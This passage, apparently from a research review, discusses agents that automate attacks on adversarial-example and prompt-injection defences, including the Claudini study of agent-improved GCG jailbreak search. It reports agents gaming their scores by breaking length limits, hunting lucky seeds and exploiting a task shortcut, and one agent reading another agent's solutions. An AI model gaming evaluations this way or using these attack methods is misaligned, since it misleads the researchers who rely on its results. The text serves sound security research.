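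Agents can also adapt attacks on language models. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* used coding assistants to attack three recent defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. The assistants read each defence's code, worked out its hidden prompts and assumptions, and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. Some adaptive attacks can therefore be automated, contrary to the 2020 claim.

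### Defences that survive a bad agent

An agent, like a person, may fail to break a defence because its code is faulty. For five entries from *AutoAdvExBench*, the next table shows accuracy after the most and least effective agent attacks, excluding agents with no recorded result. The last column shows the results people had achieved against the same defences, in some cases on different networks.

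| Defence | No attack | Best agent | Worst agent | Human attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 85.0% | 2.0% | 58.4% | 0.16% |
| Sabre, first version | 99.8% | 3.1% | 98.9% | 0% |
| Sabre, second version | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | Below an undefended model |
| Sabre, third version | 87.9% | 18.6% | 88.3% | 0% |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 83.7% | 11% |

On k-winners-take-all, Claude 3.5 Sonnet working alone cut accuracy to 2.0%. With regular advice from a second model, it cut accuracy only to 58.4%, so an evaluator who used only the advised agent might have called the defence fairly robust. On the third version of Sabre, two agents returned images that the defence classified slightly more accurately than the originals, so returning the originals unchanged would have been a stronger attack. The same was true in Sabre's own evaluation.

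Only one agent had a result against Ensemble Everything Everywhere. If the true robust accuracy R is about 11% here too, the agent's find rate q was (85.2 − 83.7) / (85.2 − 11), or about 2%.

The agents made some of the same mistakes as people. For a component that had no derivative, one agent wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the image's pixels. If the code gave that number to every pixel, FGSM would only have made the whole image evenly brighter or darker. As with the wrapper in Sabre's code, a check for vanishing gradients would have missed the error. An agent's attack therefore needs the same checks as a person's, such as running it with an unlimited budget or using the binarisation test. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* makes the agents' logs public, so readers can also inspect what they did.

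An agent's success can also mislead if it attacks a poor implementation of a published defence. The benchmark's developers warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings, so a break in the benchmark isn't conclusive evidence against the published method. One defence, DISCO, has 8.9% accuracy before any attack, which suggests that the implementation or its set-up is faulty.

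Researchers disagree about what to conclude when an automated attack fails. *AutoDojo* (2026) presents a program that writes prompt injections for a particular defence. The program succeeded against four of five defences that had withstood a fixed set of attacks. *CoDeL* (2026) reports that the program succeeded only 8.1% of the time against a new defence, and treats this as evidence of robustness. But *APEX* (2026) reports that the program did little better than the fixed attacks when used with a different model, and omits those results on the grounds that the test was too weak.

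Leaving them out was the more cautious choice. *CoDeL* partly answers this, because the same program succeeded about 42% of the time against another defence, so it was not simply broken. But a program that works against one defence may still be badly suited to another.

Using several agents reduces the risk of relying on a bad one. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) found in *Adaptive Adversaries* that three attacking models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best one alone. The three models also made three times as many attempts, which may explain part of the gain.

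### Claudini: better attacks from known parts

Some agents improve the attack algorithm itself instead of adapting it to one defence. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) used agents to improve algorithms like GCG, which search for text that makes a language model produce a chosen output. Their main agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly rewrote the search program, tested it and used the score to plan the next version.

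To make the comparison fair, Panfilov and colleagues tuned the older attacks too. They implemented 33 published methods, gave each the same computing budget, and removed most parts that were specific to jailbreaks. They caution that the scores may understate the strength of methods that relied on those parts. They then ran Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, for 100 trials on each of the 25 best methods, while the agent had about 100 experiments in total.

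Tuning alone lowered GCG's loss on targets kept back for testing from 4.43 to 3.26, averaged over five models (a lower loss means a stronger attack). The best tuned method reached 2.51, and the agent's best method reached 1.85.

The agent still had one advantage: it developed its methods on three of the five models, while Optuna used only one. Even so, its methods led on just three models. On Llama-2-7B, which the agent had worked on, tuned GCG scored 3.05 and the best of the agent's listed methods scored 3.97 (lower is better).

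Panfilov and colleagues also tried the new methods on a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection. The best method succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the strongest tuned baseline. An earlier version of the paper reported 56% for the best baseline, so the reported lead has shrunk from 44 points to 18, though the 56% and 82% may come from different sets of baselines. The 100% success rate may also overstate the danger from an attacker who can only submit text, because the search allowed token sequences that nobody could type.

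The agent in *Claudini* started with the older attacks and their results. It also had full access to the target models, several high-end graphics processors and a numerical score after every experiment. The researchers switched target models when progress stalled and could step in if the agent cheated. An agent attacking an unfamiliar defence has no working attack to start from, so *Claudini* is stronger evidence that agents can improve existing attacks than that they can adapt them to unfamiliar defences.

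Panfilov and colleagues "did not observe fundamental algorithmic novelty". In one run, at least 86 of the agent's 124 versions changed only the settings of an earlier one. The best versions combined published techniques, and an agent running on a different model, Kimi K2.6, independently reached nearly the same combination. The most original ideas were ways to free a search that had got stuck, but in this run they didn't beat the best combination. The set-up may have discouraged originality, because every experiment had to be a complete attack, which made half-formed ideas hard to test.

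This lack of novelty may not matter much for testing defences, since Tramèr and colleagues needed only known techniques to break thirteen of them. Panfilov and colleagues argue that any new defence should at least withstand attacks developed by agents, and that anyone proposing a new attack should compare it with tuned versions of older ones.

### Lowering the score without improving the attack

An agent told to lower a loss may do so without improving the attack. In one run of *Claudini*, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 versions. It then exceeded the limit on the length of the added text, searched for lucky random seeds, and started each run from the previous run's best answer. The training loss fell from 1.188 to 0.028, but these tricks didn't help on requests kept back for testing.

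Held-out tests did not catch another shortcut. In this task, the attack could use fifteen tokens to make a model produce ten random ones. Within eight attempts, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 noticed that it could put the ten target tokens in the attack's starting text. The table gives average losses on one model.

| Method | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
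| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, with the shortcut | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.5, without it | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Best tuned baseline | 1.70 | 2.45 |

The shortcut has the lowest loss in both columns because it works for any random target, but it did worse than the tuned baselines on the prompt-injection test. Panfilov and colleagues left it out of their main comparison and told the agent not to use it. A held-out set can expose a method that has memorised its training examples, but finding a flaw in the task itself requires a different task or someone to read the code.

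In another run, the GPT-5.5 agent noticed that a Claude agent was using the same processors. It read the other agent's solutions and tried to build on them, which would have ruined the comparison between the two. The researchers stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point.

*AutoRISE* (2026) lets the agent edit only the file containing the attack and uses a fixed program for scoring. This makes the score harder to tamper with, but it would not have prevented the GPT-5.5 shortcut, which was part of the attack. Scoring altered images on the real defence, as *AutoAdvExBench* does, makes such shortcuts harder, provided the scoring program itself checks that each image is within the budget.
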